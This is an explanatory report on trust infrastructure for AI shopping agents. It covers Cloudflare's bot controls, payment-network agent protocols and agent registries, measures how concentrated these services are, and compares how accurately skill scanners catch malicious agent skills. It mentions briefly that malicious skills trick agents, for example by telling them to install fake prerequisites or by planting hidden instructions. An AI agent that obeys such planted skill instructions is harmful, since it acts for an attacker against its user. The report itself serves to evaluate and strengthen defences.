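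Sites can now use a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for the user, to act against a single account behind a shared agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). If a user has the same code on every site, sites could pool their records and follow that person around the web, so a site or agent operator should check whether this is the case. Cloudflare also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which will take proposals for proving whom an agent works for to standards bodies. Cloudflare did not name the members.

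| Control | Status in November 2026 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Verified status | Live | Cloudflare, after an application |
| Search, Agent and Training settings | Live on all plans | The site owner; Cloudflare sets the defaults and sorts the bots into categories |
| Monitoring of verified bots' behaviour | Running inside Cloudflare | Cloudflare chooses what to measure |
| Public trust bands | Planned | Cloudflare |
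| Blocking by trust band | Planned, no date | The site owner will set the threshold |
| Action against one user of a shared agent | Live | The site owner |
| Standard for proving whom an agent represents | Planned | Not settled; the coalition will propose one |

An agent's operator can test the live controls without Cloudflare's help. The operator registers a new domain, puts it behind Cloudflare with the default settings, and sends the agent to one page with ads and one without, first with signed requests and then with unsigned ones. Comparing the replies shows how the agent will be treated at a shop that has kept the default settings.

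### Authority and payment

A shop that accepts an agent's order also risks a dispute with a cardholder who never approved it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which Cloudflare (2025) says it developed with Visa, adds payment information to Web Bot Auth. An agent's developer registers with Visa, which publishes the agent's key in its own directory. Each signed request carries a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. Merchants can also link the agent to a consumer's identity to recognise a returning customer.

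Mastercard's Agent Pay works much the same way, using Mastercard's directory, and American Express planned to build on Web Bot Auth too. The tag is only the agent's own statement of what it is doing, so the merchant relies on whatever information the payment network has about the cardholder's instructions to establish that the cardholder agreed to this pump at this price. Developers should take the tag's exact wording from Visa's specification, because the sample request in Lohe and Allen's post uses the generic Web Bot Auth tag, which doesn't match the validation steps they list.

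Cloudflare checks these signatures before a request reaches the shop, so the merchant doesn't have to change its own systems. In October 2025 Cloudflare also planned a ready-made rule that would admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard, even if a shop's other bot and firewall rules would block it. A merchant that turned on this rule would let the card networks choose which agents to admit. An agent that pays by bank transfer wouldn't get this exemption, however well it behaved. The shop would also depend on Cloudflare, which had an outage lasting several hours in November 2025.

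Skyfire, a start-up that builds payment tools for agents, issues identity tokens. A token is a signed record that the agent presents with its request, describing the agent and the person or business behind it. The seller can check Skyfire's signature on the token without having dealt with the buyer before, but it has to trust that Skyfire checked the buyer properly. Because the token arrives with the request, a content delivery network can check it at the same point where it checks Visa's signatures, or the seller can check it on its own server.

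The credit bureau Experian launched Agent Trust in April 2026. It includes a registry that scores agents, so it is closer to the rating services described earlier than to Visa's or Skyfire's systems. Someone has to choose a cutoff for a score, whereas a directory of keys gives a merchant a yes or no. A merchant considering the registry should ask whether the score belongs to the agent, its developer or the person using it, because a customer could be penalized for a stranger's conduct if the score isn't their own. It should also ask who sets the cutoff, because if many shops keep the same default, an agent that scores just below it would be shut out of all of them.

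### Who should keep the list of acceptable agents

In 2025 critics argued that one company should not keep the web's list of acceptable agents. The website Agent Community described Cloudflare's programme as "centralized and curated", because developers had to apply, satisfy its policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic. Cloudflare also removed bots when their traffic died down and relisted them when it returned. Agent Community accepted that this was useful quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers, but objected that the programme also acted as a gatekeeper for everyone else.

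The volume rule was hardest on agents like the one buying the pump, which runs on its owner's machine and might visit a few dozen pages a month. Cloudflare seems to have relaxed the rule, since its current *Verified bots* page lists no minimum. In July 2026 the company also promised a more open and transparent application process. But an individual's agent still has to apply or count as unverified.

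Cloudflare replies to the critics that site owners decide for themselves whom to admit, and that anyone can publish a registry in the format it proposed in October 2025, whether on GitHub or as an email attachment. A university, for example, could keep a list of research agents that any site could adopt. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* adds that the underlying protocols are open to everyone and that Cloudflare is "one option, not the whole stack".

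Publishing a registry is easier than getting websites to consult it. When Cloudflare proposed the format, it provided demonstration code that let Caddy, a web server program, import several registries at once, but it was still working on adding registries to its own bot controls. So a rival list was easiest to use for people who ran their own servers and knew how to configure them, unlike the pump dealer, who pays Cloudflare to avoid this kind of work.

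Owners who open the settings do choose, but they choose categories of bots. Cloudflare decides which bots belong in each category and reserves the right to move a bot whose behaviour doesn't match its application. One optional feature writes a site's robots.txt file from Cloudflare's list and, as PPC Land reports, periodically refreshes the names in it, so the list of bots a site turns away can change without the owner doing anything. Alvey (2026) complains in *One size doesn’t fit all* that the categories are too coarse for large publishers. One publisher might want to admit every bot except Perplexity's because it is negotiating a deal with Perplexity, while another might already have a deal and want to keep out OpenAI.

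Cloudflare's own argument for good behaviour is also hard to reconcile with its reply. In July 2026 it pointed out that more than 20% of web domains sit behind its network, and called the loss of trusted status there "a deterrent with teeth". Losing that status would be only a nuisance if every site decided independently, so the deterrent depends on many sites following Cloudflare's judgement.

In Cloudflare's defence, a small shop can't investigate thousands of agents, and any product needs a default setting. Admitting every agent by default would also be a choice, and site owners would bear the consequences. Open protocols help somewhat, since they let a site switch networks without every agent having to change how it identifies itself. But they don't determine whose list the software checks first. Chrome, Edge and Firefox are helping develop PACT, another protocol for establishing trust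 in agents, but Search Engine Journal still expects Cloudflare to gain more control over the infrastructure agents rely on.

The reply would be much stronger if customers could select another organisation's registry from the same menu as Cloudflare's own. It would also help to know how many owners change the default settings. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1% block search crawlers, but these figures don't separate owners who chose a setting from those who kept the default, and they don't cover agents. A better measure would be the share of domains added since 15 September 2026 whose owners have changed the Agent setting, which Cloudflare could publish.

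## Measuring how much depends on a few services

An inventory lists each service once, whether an agent consults it once a year or before opening every page. To find out how much depends on each service, an operator can count how many of the agent's decisions use it, trace its data to the source, calculate how concentrated the sources are, and then try to replace the largest one.

### Counting decisions

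A decision is any point where a verdict could have changed what the agent did. The operator counts decisions at the enforcement point over a fixed period, such as a month. For each one, the operator records which service supplied the verdict and whether software acted on it without human approval.

A service's own traffic figures are a poor measure of how much depends on it, because many checks never leave the user's machine. According to Waterfox's *How does built-in Phishing and Malware Protection work?*, the Waterfox browser checks pages against lists that it downloads about every 30 minutes. A user might open a hundred harmless pages between downloads without sending the lists' supplier anything. In *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) describe a similar arrangement for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to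 tools. Only a few applications query the central MCP registry, but they keep copies and serve them to millions of users.

Counting the items that a service has judged is also misleading, as the market for web certificates shows. A certificate authority signs certificates to vouch that a cryptographic key belongs to a given website. In June 2025, Unmitigated Risk's *WebPKI Market Analysis* compared the number of certificates each authority issued with the number of times Firefox relied on them. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, issued 46.1% of certificates but ranked third by Firefox use, behind Google and DigiCert. DigiCert issued only 8.3%, but its customers include Facebook and Instagram. Firefox has few users, so the order may differ in other browsers, but an authority with many small customers will look bigger in a count of certificates than in a count of visits.

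It is best to count links, skills, files and sellers separately. The agent that bought the washing-machine pump may open hundreds of pages for every seller it pays, so a combined total would consist mostly of links.

### Tracing each brand to its source

To fill in the upstream suppliers on the inventory form, the operator should ask each vendor in writing whose data it uses, which company's AI model judges the evidence, if any, and who supplies its identity checks. *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau*, from theCUBE Research, reports that Skyfire supplies the identity layer for Experian's agent registry and that F5, a network security company, has built Skyfire's tokens into its bot defences. A shop that bought both products as a safeguard would still have only one identity supplier, Skyfire.

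Published statistics can also hide the supplier. W3Techs' *Market share yearly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026) puts the authority IdenTrust at 55.3% of websites on 1 January 2024 and 0.1% a year later, while Let's Encrypt went from 9.2% to 63.3%. The shift came from how W3Techs counts certificates, not from half the web changing supplier. According to a thread on Let's Encrypt's forum, *IdenTrust is № 1*, W3Techs goes by the organisation named in the root, or top-level key, and Let's Encrypt's certificates had led back to a root that belonged to IdenTrust. The EFF, a digital rights group, had pointed out years earlier that Let's Encrypt appeared under IdenTrust's name for this reason.

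The same thing may be happening now with Google. On 11 November 2026, W3Techs ranked GlobalSign second, with 22.1% of websites, and did not list Google. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026), which counts certificates issued in the four weeks to 19 June, ranks Google second with 13.5% and includes GlobalSign only in the 0.3% shared by all unnamed authorities. Most of GlobalSign's share on W3Techs is probably Google's certificates under a GlobalSign root.

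If a vendor won't name its sources, the operator can send the same items to two services and compare the replies. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 agent skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 6,032 of these were flagged by only one scanner, and just 33 by all five. Agreement between pairs of scanners was also low, so it is unlikely that any scanner simply resold another's verdicts.

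High agreement between services is harder to interpret, because even independent services should agree about a well-known virus. Wrongly flagging the same harmless items is better evidence that they share a source.

### Calculating concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of suppliers, meaning the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index. If four services each handle a quarter of the lookups, the index is 0.25 and the effective number is 4.

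Suppose three services answer 70%, 20% and 10% of an agent's lookups.

| Where the data come from | Calculation | Index | Effective suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each service has its own data | 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| The smallest resells the largest one's data | 0.8² + 0.2² | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Both smaller services resell the largest one's data | 1² | 1.00 | 1 |

The index is also the chance that two lookups picked at random went to the same supplier. In the first row, that happens slightly more than half the time, even though the operator has three contracts. The case of a reseller that adds some data of its own falls between two rows, so the operator can calculate the index both ways and report the range.

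Economists often write the shares as percentages, which turns 0.54 into 5,400. The Internet Society's *About the Market Concentration Data* pairs the index with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (perfect equality) to 1. It is less useful here because two services with half the market each would score 0, even though the operator would still have only two suppliers.

### Trying to switch

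A high index matters less if users can leave quickly. The most direct test is to disconnect the main service, connect a substitute, and time how long it takes until the agent can work again. The operator should then run last month's decisions through the substitute and count how many change. A cutoff of 0.7 may admit far more sellers on the substitute's scale than on the main service's, so the switching time should include the time spent choosing a new cutoff.

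Switching is easiest where products are interchangeable, as certificates are, because browsers accept one from any authority they trust. W3Techs' *Changes in the usage of Let's Encrypt* (2026) shows steady movement to and from Let's Encrypt. On 13 February 2026, 4.25% of the sites using Let's Encrypt had recently come from another authority, and 4.13% had recently left. Some site owners may not have noticed the switch, since hosting companies often choose the certificate.

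Switching between browser warning lists is much harder. Microsoft gives other browsers no way to query SmartScreen for web addresses, according to *Browser-Based Fraud Protection in Alternate Browsers*, an unsigned guide from Slight Future. A browser maker that wants to leave Google's list may therefore have to build its own, as DuckDuckGo did. For agent registries, theCUBE Research describes closed scoring models, per-query charges and "no exit path". Its writer is promoting a rival approach, so a buyer should check these claims with the vendor.

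The test should also record who is able to switch, since an agent's owner cannot change the network that a shop uses.

### The published figures

There seems to be no reliable published market share for agent reputation services. Nobody has reported what proportion of agents' link checks go to VirusTotal or how many merchants consult Experian's registry. The nearest attempt is *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), which applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to MCP servers that agents reach over the internet. It measures concentration among tool hosts rather than reputation services, and outsiders can measure less about servers that require a login.

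Older markets have better figures. Chrome, Firefox and Safari all rely on Google's Safe Browsing for phishing warnings, as DuckDuckGo points out. TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) gives Chrome 68.6% of human web traffic from July to September 2026 and Safari 17.8%. Its *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) gives Firefox 3.7%. Google's list therefore covers up to about 90% of human browsing. The true figure is lower because some people turn the warnings off. Safari also uses a list from Tencent on devices with their region set to mainland China, as Apple said in 2019 in iMore's *Here's Apple's statement on Safari Fraudulent Website Warning and Tencent*. Google claims in the undated *Making the world's information safely accessible* that Safe Browsing protects over five billion devices and half the world's online population.

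Browser shares are a poor guide to agents, which may not use a consumer browser. Bots made 39.75% of the requests Cloudflare saw on 30 September 2026, up from 33.44% on 1 September.

W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) reports that 23.9% of all websites used Cloudflare as a reverse proxy, an intermediary that can filter visitors, on 16 July 2026. Among sites with a known reverse proxy, Cloudflare's share was 83.9%. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of reverse proxy services for websites* (2026) shows Cloudflare growing from 19.2% of websites in April 2025 to 22.0% in April 2026, while its main rivals' shares stayed flat. The site owners' settings determine how many of these sites block agents.

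Applying the formula to the available shares gives the following results.

| What is counted | Date | Largest share | Index | Effective suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human web traffic, by browser | Q3 2026 | Chrome, 68.6% | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| The same traffic, by main source of warnings | Q3 2026 | Google, up to 90% | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| Websites with a known reverse proxy | 30 December 2025 | Cloudflare, 81.9% | 0.68 | 1.5 |
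| Websites, by owner of the certificate's root | 11 November 2026 | Let's Encrypt, 67.5% | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| Certificate records in public logs | Q3 2026 | Let's Encrypt, 50.9% | 0.31 | 3.3 |

The reverse proxy row uses the full list of shares in W3Techs (2025). Concentration is lower among popular sites. After Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, the Internet Society reported that the index for content delivery networks on the 10,000 most visited websites had risen from 2,448 in June 2021 to 3,410. Anything above 2,500 counts as high. An index of 3,410 is equivalent to about 2.9 effective suppliers. An agent that shops mostly at large retailers therefore probably depends less on Cloudflare than one that visits small parts dealers.

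The last row comes from TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which also shows that a provider's share can change without a similar change in the market. Let's Encrypt's share of records fell from 69.6% to 50.9% in a year, but its number of records fell only 3.1%. Most of the drop in share occurred because Cloudflare, which collects the data, started to see more of the other authorities' records. Researchers tracking concentration over time should check the raw counts before concluding that it has fallen.

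### Why these markets concentrate

A service that handles more queries tends to get better data. Google says that Safe Browsing gets better at detecting malicious content when Chrome users share extra information about risky events. The service with the most users has the best chance of detecting a new fraud early, and a reputation for doing so attracts more users.

Customers also get verdicts free with something they already have. Google lets developers use Safe Browsing at no charge, and Cloudflare's customers get its bot categories with their network service. The effect is easiest to see in certificates. Let's Encrypt, Google and Amazon, which charge nothing for a standard certificate, issued 77.2% of all certificates in the four weeks to 19 June 2026. Unmitigated Risk notes that platforms such as Wix, which build on Google's cloud, automatically get Google's certificates. Experian is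 taking a similar approach with its agent registry by partnering with networks that sites already use, including Akamai in May 2026 and Fastly in July.

Buyers also think about how they would defend their choice after a failure. If an agent pays a fraudster, the manager responsible will find it easier to explain having used the best-known service than a cheaper one the board has never heard of. This gives the leading service an advantage even when a rival is just as accurate, though it is hard to measure how many purchases it decides.

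### What works against concentration

Language models have made some kinds of judging very cheap. Holzbauer and colleagues had a model compare skills that scanners had flagged with the software projects they came from. Each comparison cost about one cent, or a fifth of a cent when the model could reuse earlier parts of its input. Checking 200,000 skills would cost roughly $1,900, or $420 with that reuse, which a university group could afford. Cheap models will probably do more for competition in skill scanning than in link checking, because a newcomer can read a skill's files as easily as an established firm can but can't see which links have recently attacked other companies' users.

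Open standards make it easier to change suppliers. Singh and colleagues compare five registry designs, only some of which need a central operator. With A2A Agent Cards, each agent's owner publishes a description at a standard address. In the AGNTCY directory, a record's name is computed from its contents, so any registry holding the same record can replace any other. Standards for judging agents are less developed. theCUBE Research observes that the identity protocols are open, while conduct scoring is splitting into closed systems whose records don't transfer.

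The market also has plenty of entrants. Besides Experian, the payments company Nuvei has announced a registry with risk scores for agents, and theCUBE Research expects Chinese and European registries before long. It is doubtful that they will make the market less concentrated. Sectigo, a leading certificate authority in January 2016, fell from 40.7% of websites then to 4.6% in November 2026 by W3Techs' count, but most of that market went to a new leader.

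### Market share and power

How much a service can block depends on how agents combine the answers they get, which its share of lookups doesn't measure. Suppose an agent asks three services about every purchase and stops if any one objects. Each service answers a third of the lookups and the effective number of services is 3, yet each can block every purchase on its own. If the agent stops only when at least two object, no service can block a purchase alone.

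ClawHub's scanners differ in the same way. NVIDIA's scanner could not block a skill by itself, but the gap in Tencent's was enough to keep out every skill with a compiled Python file.

Safari may be another case. In the summer of 2026, developers reported in *Possible increase in false positive “Fraudulent Website Warning” detections in Safari (2026)*, a thread on Apple's forum, that Safari was warning visitors away from new sites that Google's list didn't flag. One developer found that Safari stores a separate list supplied by Apple. Apple hasn't confirmed this in the thread, and the affected sites shared a hosting company under US sanctions, so the warnings may have had some basis. If the developer is right, Apple can put a warning in front of nearly a fifth of human web traffic without Google's agreement.

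Symantec held 31.2% of the certificate market in February 2015, but that large share did not protect it. Browser makers stopped trusting its certificates in 2018, and it sold the business.

An operator should record both each service's share of lookups and the percentage of decisions that the service could block on its own. A service that answers 5% of lookups but can block every payment above 500 euros needs a backup and a named contact more urgently than one that answers 80% but only adds a note to the log.

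## Testing how often the verdicts are wrong

A service that can block every payment on its own is a much bigger problem if it is often wrong. The number of items it flags doesn't show its error rate. To measure that, someone has to judge which items are harmful without seeing the service's verdicts, then compare the two. Researchers tested skill scanners in several ways in 2026. Their methods would also work for verdicts on links and sellers, but their results apply only to skill scanners.

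### Flag rates on three marketplaces

In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues compared the security labels that three skill marketplaces showed their users. SkillsDirectory marked 6.0% of its skills as suspicious or malicious, Skills.sh 23.0% and ClawHub 46.8%. Most of the gap between ClawHub and Skills.sh probably comes from differences in the scanners rather than in the skills, because Cisco's skill scanner flagged similar shares of both collections (16.7% on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh).

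The researchers then had a language model check whether flagged skills made sense as part of their software projects. A skill that reads cloud passwords looks alarming on its own but ordinary in a project for managing cloud servers. They started with 8,153 pairs of a skill and a code repository where both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analyser had flagged the skill. They sampled 3,000 pairs and could download 2,887, of which the model still classified only 15 (0.52%) as suspicious.

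Most of the skills flagged by both scanners were probably false positives. The figure of 0.52% implies that more than 99% were, but it is very uncertain. The model read only short excerpts, with at most 100 lines from each of three code files, so it could have missed something malicious further down. An attacker can also build a respectable-looking project around a malicious skill. The check excluded ClawHub, which had the highest flag rate, because its skills had no GitHub repository to compare. Human reviewers looked at just 18 repositories and judged all of them benign, but even if 15% of the repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

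### Three scanners on one registry

Koc and colleagues recorded the verdicts of VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's own search for risky code patterns on the same 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, and in 81.9% of those cases only one did. All three flagged 468 skills, 0.69% of the total. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was at most 0.082 for any pair of scanners.

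The scanners tended to flag different kinds of skill. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawScan, the registry's final reviewer, called suspicious, but only 6.8% of those it called malicious. VirusTotal flagged 12.7% of the suspicious skills and 72.8% of the malicious ones. Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners specialise and that their disagreement is not a defect. The researchers work for NVIDIA and OpenClaw, which make two of the three scanners, so they had an interest in that conclusion, but they published the data, so others can check it.

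A bigger limitation is that the labels are ClawScan's own verdicts rather than human ones, and ClawScan uses the scanners' results to reach them. VirusTotal's 72.8% may therefore partly measure how much ClawScan relied on VirusTotal. Koc and colleagues warn against treating these labels as the truth. Their data show how often the scanners agree but not how often they are right.

### Comparing verdicts with human labels

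*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, September 2026) added human labels. In its June snapshot of ClawHub, 61,990 skills had a usable verdict from each of three scanners: a static scanner that searches for code patterns, a scanner based on a large language model (LLM), and VirusTotal. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of these skills, or 38%.

To check the scanners' verdicts, the researchers needed the exact files behind each listing. The public archive of ClawHub's skills had gone offline since March, so they used their own copy from 20 March and kept only skills whose latest version matched it in every file. This left 276 skills. They drew 180 of these, 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. The unflagged cases let them look for harmful skills that every scanner had missed.

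Two reviewers, with seven and five years' experience, labelled every case separately without seeing the scanners' output, then discussed the cases they disagreed on. In the end, they flagged 69 cases and left 111 unflagged. A flag meant that the reviewers saw a definite concern that deserved human review, perhaps about privacy or money, but it did not prove malice. For example, they could flag a skill that quietly copied a user's notes to an outside server even if its author meant no harm.

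The researchers weighted each case by the number of skills it represented in the pool. The table gives their results as percentages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | VirusTotal | Static scanner | LLM scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 25.11 (19.44 to 31.08) | 21.67 (16.53 to 27.27) | 61.06 (52.86 to 70.17) |
| Specificity | 84.54 (80.95 to 87.72) | 95.38 (91.97 to 98.55) | 81.28 (76.07 to 86.71) |
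| Precision | 50.74 (38.92 to 62.55) | 74.84 (57.25 to 91.94) | 67.40 (56.14 to 78.15) |

The LLM scanner found the most skills worth flagging, and the static scanner raised the fewest false alarms. Their precision intervals overlap too much to tell which was more precise. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% (weighted) of the skills that no scanner flagged.

The pool is less than half a percent of the 61,990 skills and contains none published after 20 March. Xiong and Zhang therefore apply the rates only to the pool, not to ClawHub as a whole.

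### What happens when harm is rare

About half of VirusTotal's flags were correct in this pool, but the pool contained many skills worth flagging. The published rates imply a share of about 39%. Suppose that an operator scans 10,000 skills, of which 100 are harmful, and that VirusTotal's sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

1. VirusTotal catches 25.11% of the 100 harmful skills, or about 25, and misses 75.
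2. It wrongly flags 15.46% of the 9,900 harmless skills, or about 1,530.
3. Its precision is 25 ÷ (25 + 1,530), or about 1.6%.

An operator who blocked every flagged skill would reject about 60 harmless skills for each harmful one. The other two scanners do somewhat better, but most of their flags would also be wrong.

| Scanner | Harmful skills caught, of 100 | Harmless skills flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
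|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 61 | about 1,850 | 3.2% |
| Static | 22 | about 460 | 4.5% |
| VirusTotal | 25 | about 1,530 | 1.6% |

VirusTotal may well catch more than 25% of outright malware, because the reviewers also flagged problems that antivirus engines don't look for. But even if it caught all 100 harmful skills, the 1,530 false positives would limit its precision to only about 6%.

Harm may also be rarer than 1 in 100. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. At that rate, VirusTotal's precision would be about 0.3%. The count of 157 may be too high, since *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the same skills and confirmed malicious intent in only 95. But the original search may also have missed some malicious skills.

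The same calculation helps in interpreting a vendor's results. *SkillScreen* (2026) reports a detector that catches 95.6% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 3.3% of harmless ones. About 99% of its flags would be right in a test set where 77% of the skills were malicious, but only about 23% would be right in a registry where 1% are malicious. Even that lower figure is much better than those for the scanners above.

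### Why the rates may not carry over

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new collection, and they often don't. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words that skills contain. It wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless skills from the sources used in training. On skills from sources not used in training, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones, apparently because it had learned to treat an unfamiliar writing style as a sign of harm.

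Ready-made scanners also vary in how much they catch. Without a language model, SkillSpector caught 52% of the malicious skills in Yang and colleagues' collection and none of those from the unfamiliar sources that Wang and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues gave it only each skill's main instruction file, which may explain part of the difference.

A collection can also be too uniform. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills found on ClawHub, and 86.3% used the same trick, telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. A scanner that recognised only this trick would score well on those skills and could miss most other attacks.

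Xiong and Zhang's table no longer describes ClawHub accurately, because ClawHub had stopped listing VirusTotal in its audits by late November. That month, Yang and colleagues published a study testing the scanners that replaced the earlier arrangement on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills.

| Scanner | Language model | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static rules | None | 7.4% | 0% |
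| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% |
| SkillSpector | DeepSeek-V4 | 85.8% | 10.3% |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| A.I.G | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% |
| A.I.G | DeepSeek-V4 | 79.8% | 7.3% |
| A.I.G | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |

These results look better than Xiong and Zhang's, but the test was easier. Yang and colleagues left out skills that were risky but not malicious and skills whose intent was unclear. Researchers had built most of the malicious skills for testing. The results also don't measure ClawScan's final verdicts.

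Changing SkillSpector's language model from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 tripled its false alarms, so a buyer who knows only the scanner's name can't tell which error rate to expect.

### Disagreement as error or as difference in scope

Two scanners can disagree without either being wrong. An antivirus engine that passes a skill that requests access to a user's whole mailbox hasn't made a mistake, because it only checks for malware. Koc and colleagues explain most of the disagreement this way. Xiong and Zhang are more cautious and say that low overlap alone doesn't show that the scanners complement each other.

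Differences in scope can explain many of VirusTotal's misses, but they don't explain its false alarms nearly as well. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers were looking for a wider range of problems than malware, so they should have flagged any skill that contained malware. Yet they passed about half of the skills that VirusTotal flagged. In each case, either VirusTotal's engines were wrong or the reviewers overlooked malware.

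A scanner's verdict can also change when it is run again on the same skill, and differences in scope can't explain that. Yang and colleagues ran the LLM-based scanners three times on the same skills with the same model. On one collection of real-world skills, A.I.G's verdict changed between runs for 64.3% of skills and SkillSpector's for 57.4%. That collection was unusually hard, but on the constructed collections the two scanners still changed their verdicts on 11% to 39% of skills. Their overall accuracy scores moved much less, because mistakes in one run were partly offset by different mistakes in another, but a publisher's skill could still be blocked on a bad run.

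Yang and colleagues also examined why the scanners were wrong. Of the findings that led to false alarms, 36% concerned access to credentials or local settings that the skill usually needed for its job. One scanner blocked a telephone skill for sending its access key to the company that had issued the key. In 64% to 90% of the malicious skills that LLM-based scanners missed, depending on the scanner, the scanner had detected the malicious part but then rated it too low or dismissed it. An operator who receives the individual findings along with the verdict may be able to catch some of these errors.

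### Running a test

An operator can test a service with the following procedure:

1. Write down what counts as harmful, including how to treat cases that nobody can decide. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), which tested a scanner for MCP servers, counted undecidable cases as false positives so that the scanner's precision would not look better than it was.
2. Draw random samples of flagged and unflagged items from those the operator's own agents encounter. Save an exact copy of each item.
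3. Add a separate set of known harmful items, covering several kinds of attack. Use it only to measure sensitivity.
4. Have two people who don't work for the vendor label every item without seeing the verdicts. Record how often they differ before they discuss their answers.
5. Run the service on every item at least three times, and note the version, the language model and any scans that fail.
6. Weight the results to match the full collection, and calculate precision, sensitivity and specificity with intervals.
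7. Recalculate precision for the share of harmful items expected in practice. Repeat the test whenever the scanner, model or threshold changes.

The weighting in step 6 can make the sensitivity estimate very uncertain. Suppose a scanner flags 1,000 of 10,000 skills. Reviewers label 100 of the flagged skills and find 20 harmful, then label 100 of the 9,000 unflagged skills and find 1 harmful. Each labelled skill represents 10 skills in the flagged group and 90 in the unflagged group, so the scanner caught an estimated 200 harmful skills and missed 90, a sensitivity of about 69%. The estimate would be 53% if the reviewers had found 2 harmful skills in the unflagged sample, and 100% if they had found none. The known harmful items in step 3 provide a steadier estimate, but only for the kinds of attack they include.

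It also helps to calculate precision separately for each type of finding. The MCP scanner's overall precision was 56%, based on 414 human labels. Precision was 79% to 93% for simple patterns, such as a software dependency with no fixed version, but only 17% to 24% for findings that depended on how a program later used a value. An operator could reasonably block tools automatically based on the simple findings and send the rest to a person for review.

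Vendors sometimes help write the tests for their own products. Tencent, which makes A.I.G, produced the SkillTrustBench test set with a university in Shenzhen. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which introduced the test set, reports F1 scores above 0.98 for A.I.G with the strongest models. F1 combines precision and sensitivity. Yang and colleagues tested A.I.G on a sample from the same set and got an average of 0.865 with Qwen3.6. The different models and scoring rules may explain the gap, but an operator should still ask who chose and labelled the cases in any test a vendor cites.

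The same steps work for a link check or a seller score, though labelling sellers takes longer because the tester may have to place small orders and wait to see whether anything arrives.

### What a service should publish

Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries show each scanner's version, what it examined and whether its result was inconclusive, rather than reduce everything to one badge. Koc and colleagues also want future releases of their dataset to record when each scanner ran and which model it used. A useful record for a skill that reads washing-machine diagrams might look like the following invented example.

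| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Scanner 2.4, using Qwen3.6 |
| Date | 3 November 2026, 14:10 UTC |
| Scope | Looked for hidden instructions and excessive permissions; did not run the code |
| Coverage | Read 11 of 12 files; one was too large |
| Result | No problem found in the files read |
| Unknown | The contents of the remaining file |
| Tested accuracy | A link to error rates for this version, with the share of harmful items in the test |

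Unknown results need the most care because software can easily turn them into a yes or a no. Yang and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner blocked some harmless skills because it couldn't read enough of them. It also let some malicious skills through because their instructions were too long to send to the language model. In both cases, it should have reported that the scan was incomplete. OpenClaw already labels unfinished and failed audits on ClawHub "Pending" and "Error", so an agent's software can treat them differently from "Pass". It also shows how much power a skill has separately from whether the audit found a problem. But it hides low-confidence findings from the public page, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the scanners detected and dismissed.

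Outsiders also need the files that the service judged. ClawHub offers the ClawScan tool and a public dataset that it updates every week. If it also kept old versions of skills available, researchers could check past verdicts on far more than 276 skills.

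## Preparing for errors and outages that reach many agents at once

A service's tested error rate shows how many honest sites it wrongly blocks, but not whether other services block the same sites. If they do, those sites can't reach customers through the other services either.

### What sharing a feed changes

Suppose five platforms run shopping agents, bring in equal numbers of customers, and each wrongly block 1% of honest sites. An honest site loses 1% of its agent customers on average, whether or not the platforms share a reputation feed. If they share one, they all block the same sites, so an honest site has a 1 in 100 chance of being blocked by all five. If their errors are independent, that chance is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion.

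Among a million honest sites, the shared feed would block 10,000 from all five platforms. Five independent feeds would block about 49,000 from at least one, but nearly all of those sites would lose only a fifth of their agent customers, which a shop is more likely to survive.

Copying falls between these cases. Suppose four of the five vendors each copy the fifth's verdict on a random share *c* of sites and judge the rest independently. Each vendor still wrongly blocks 1% of sites, and the chance that all five wrongly block a given site is 0.01 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.01)⁴.

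| Share of verdicts copied | Chance of complete exclusion | Sites excluded per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 1 in 710,000 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,540 | 650 |
| 90% | 1 in 152 | 6,590 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

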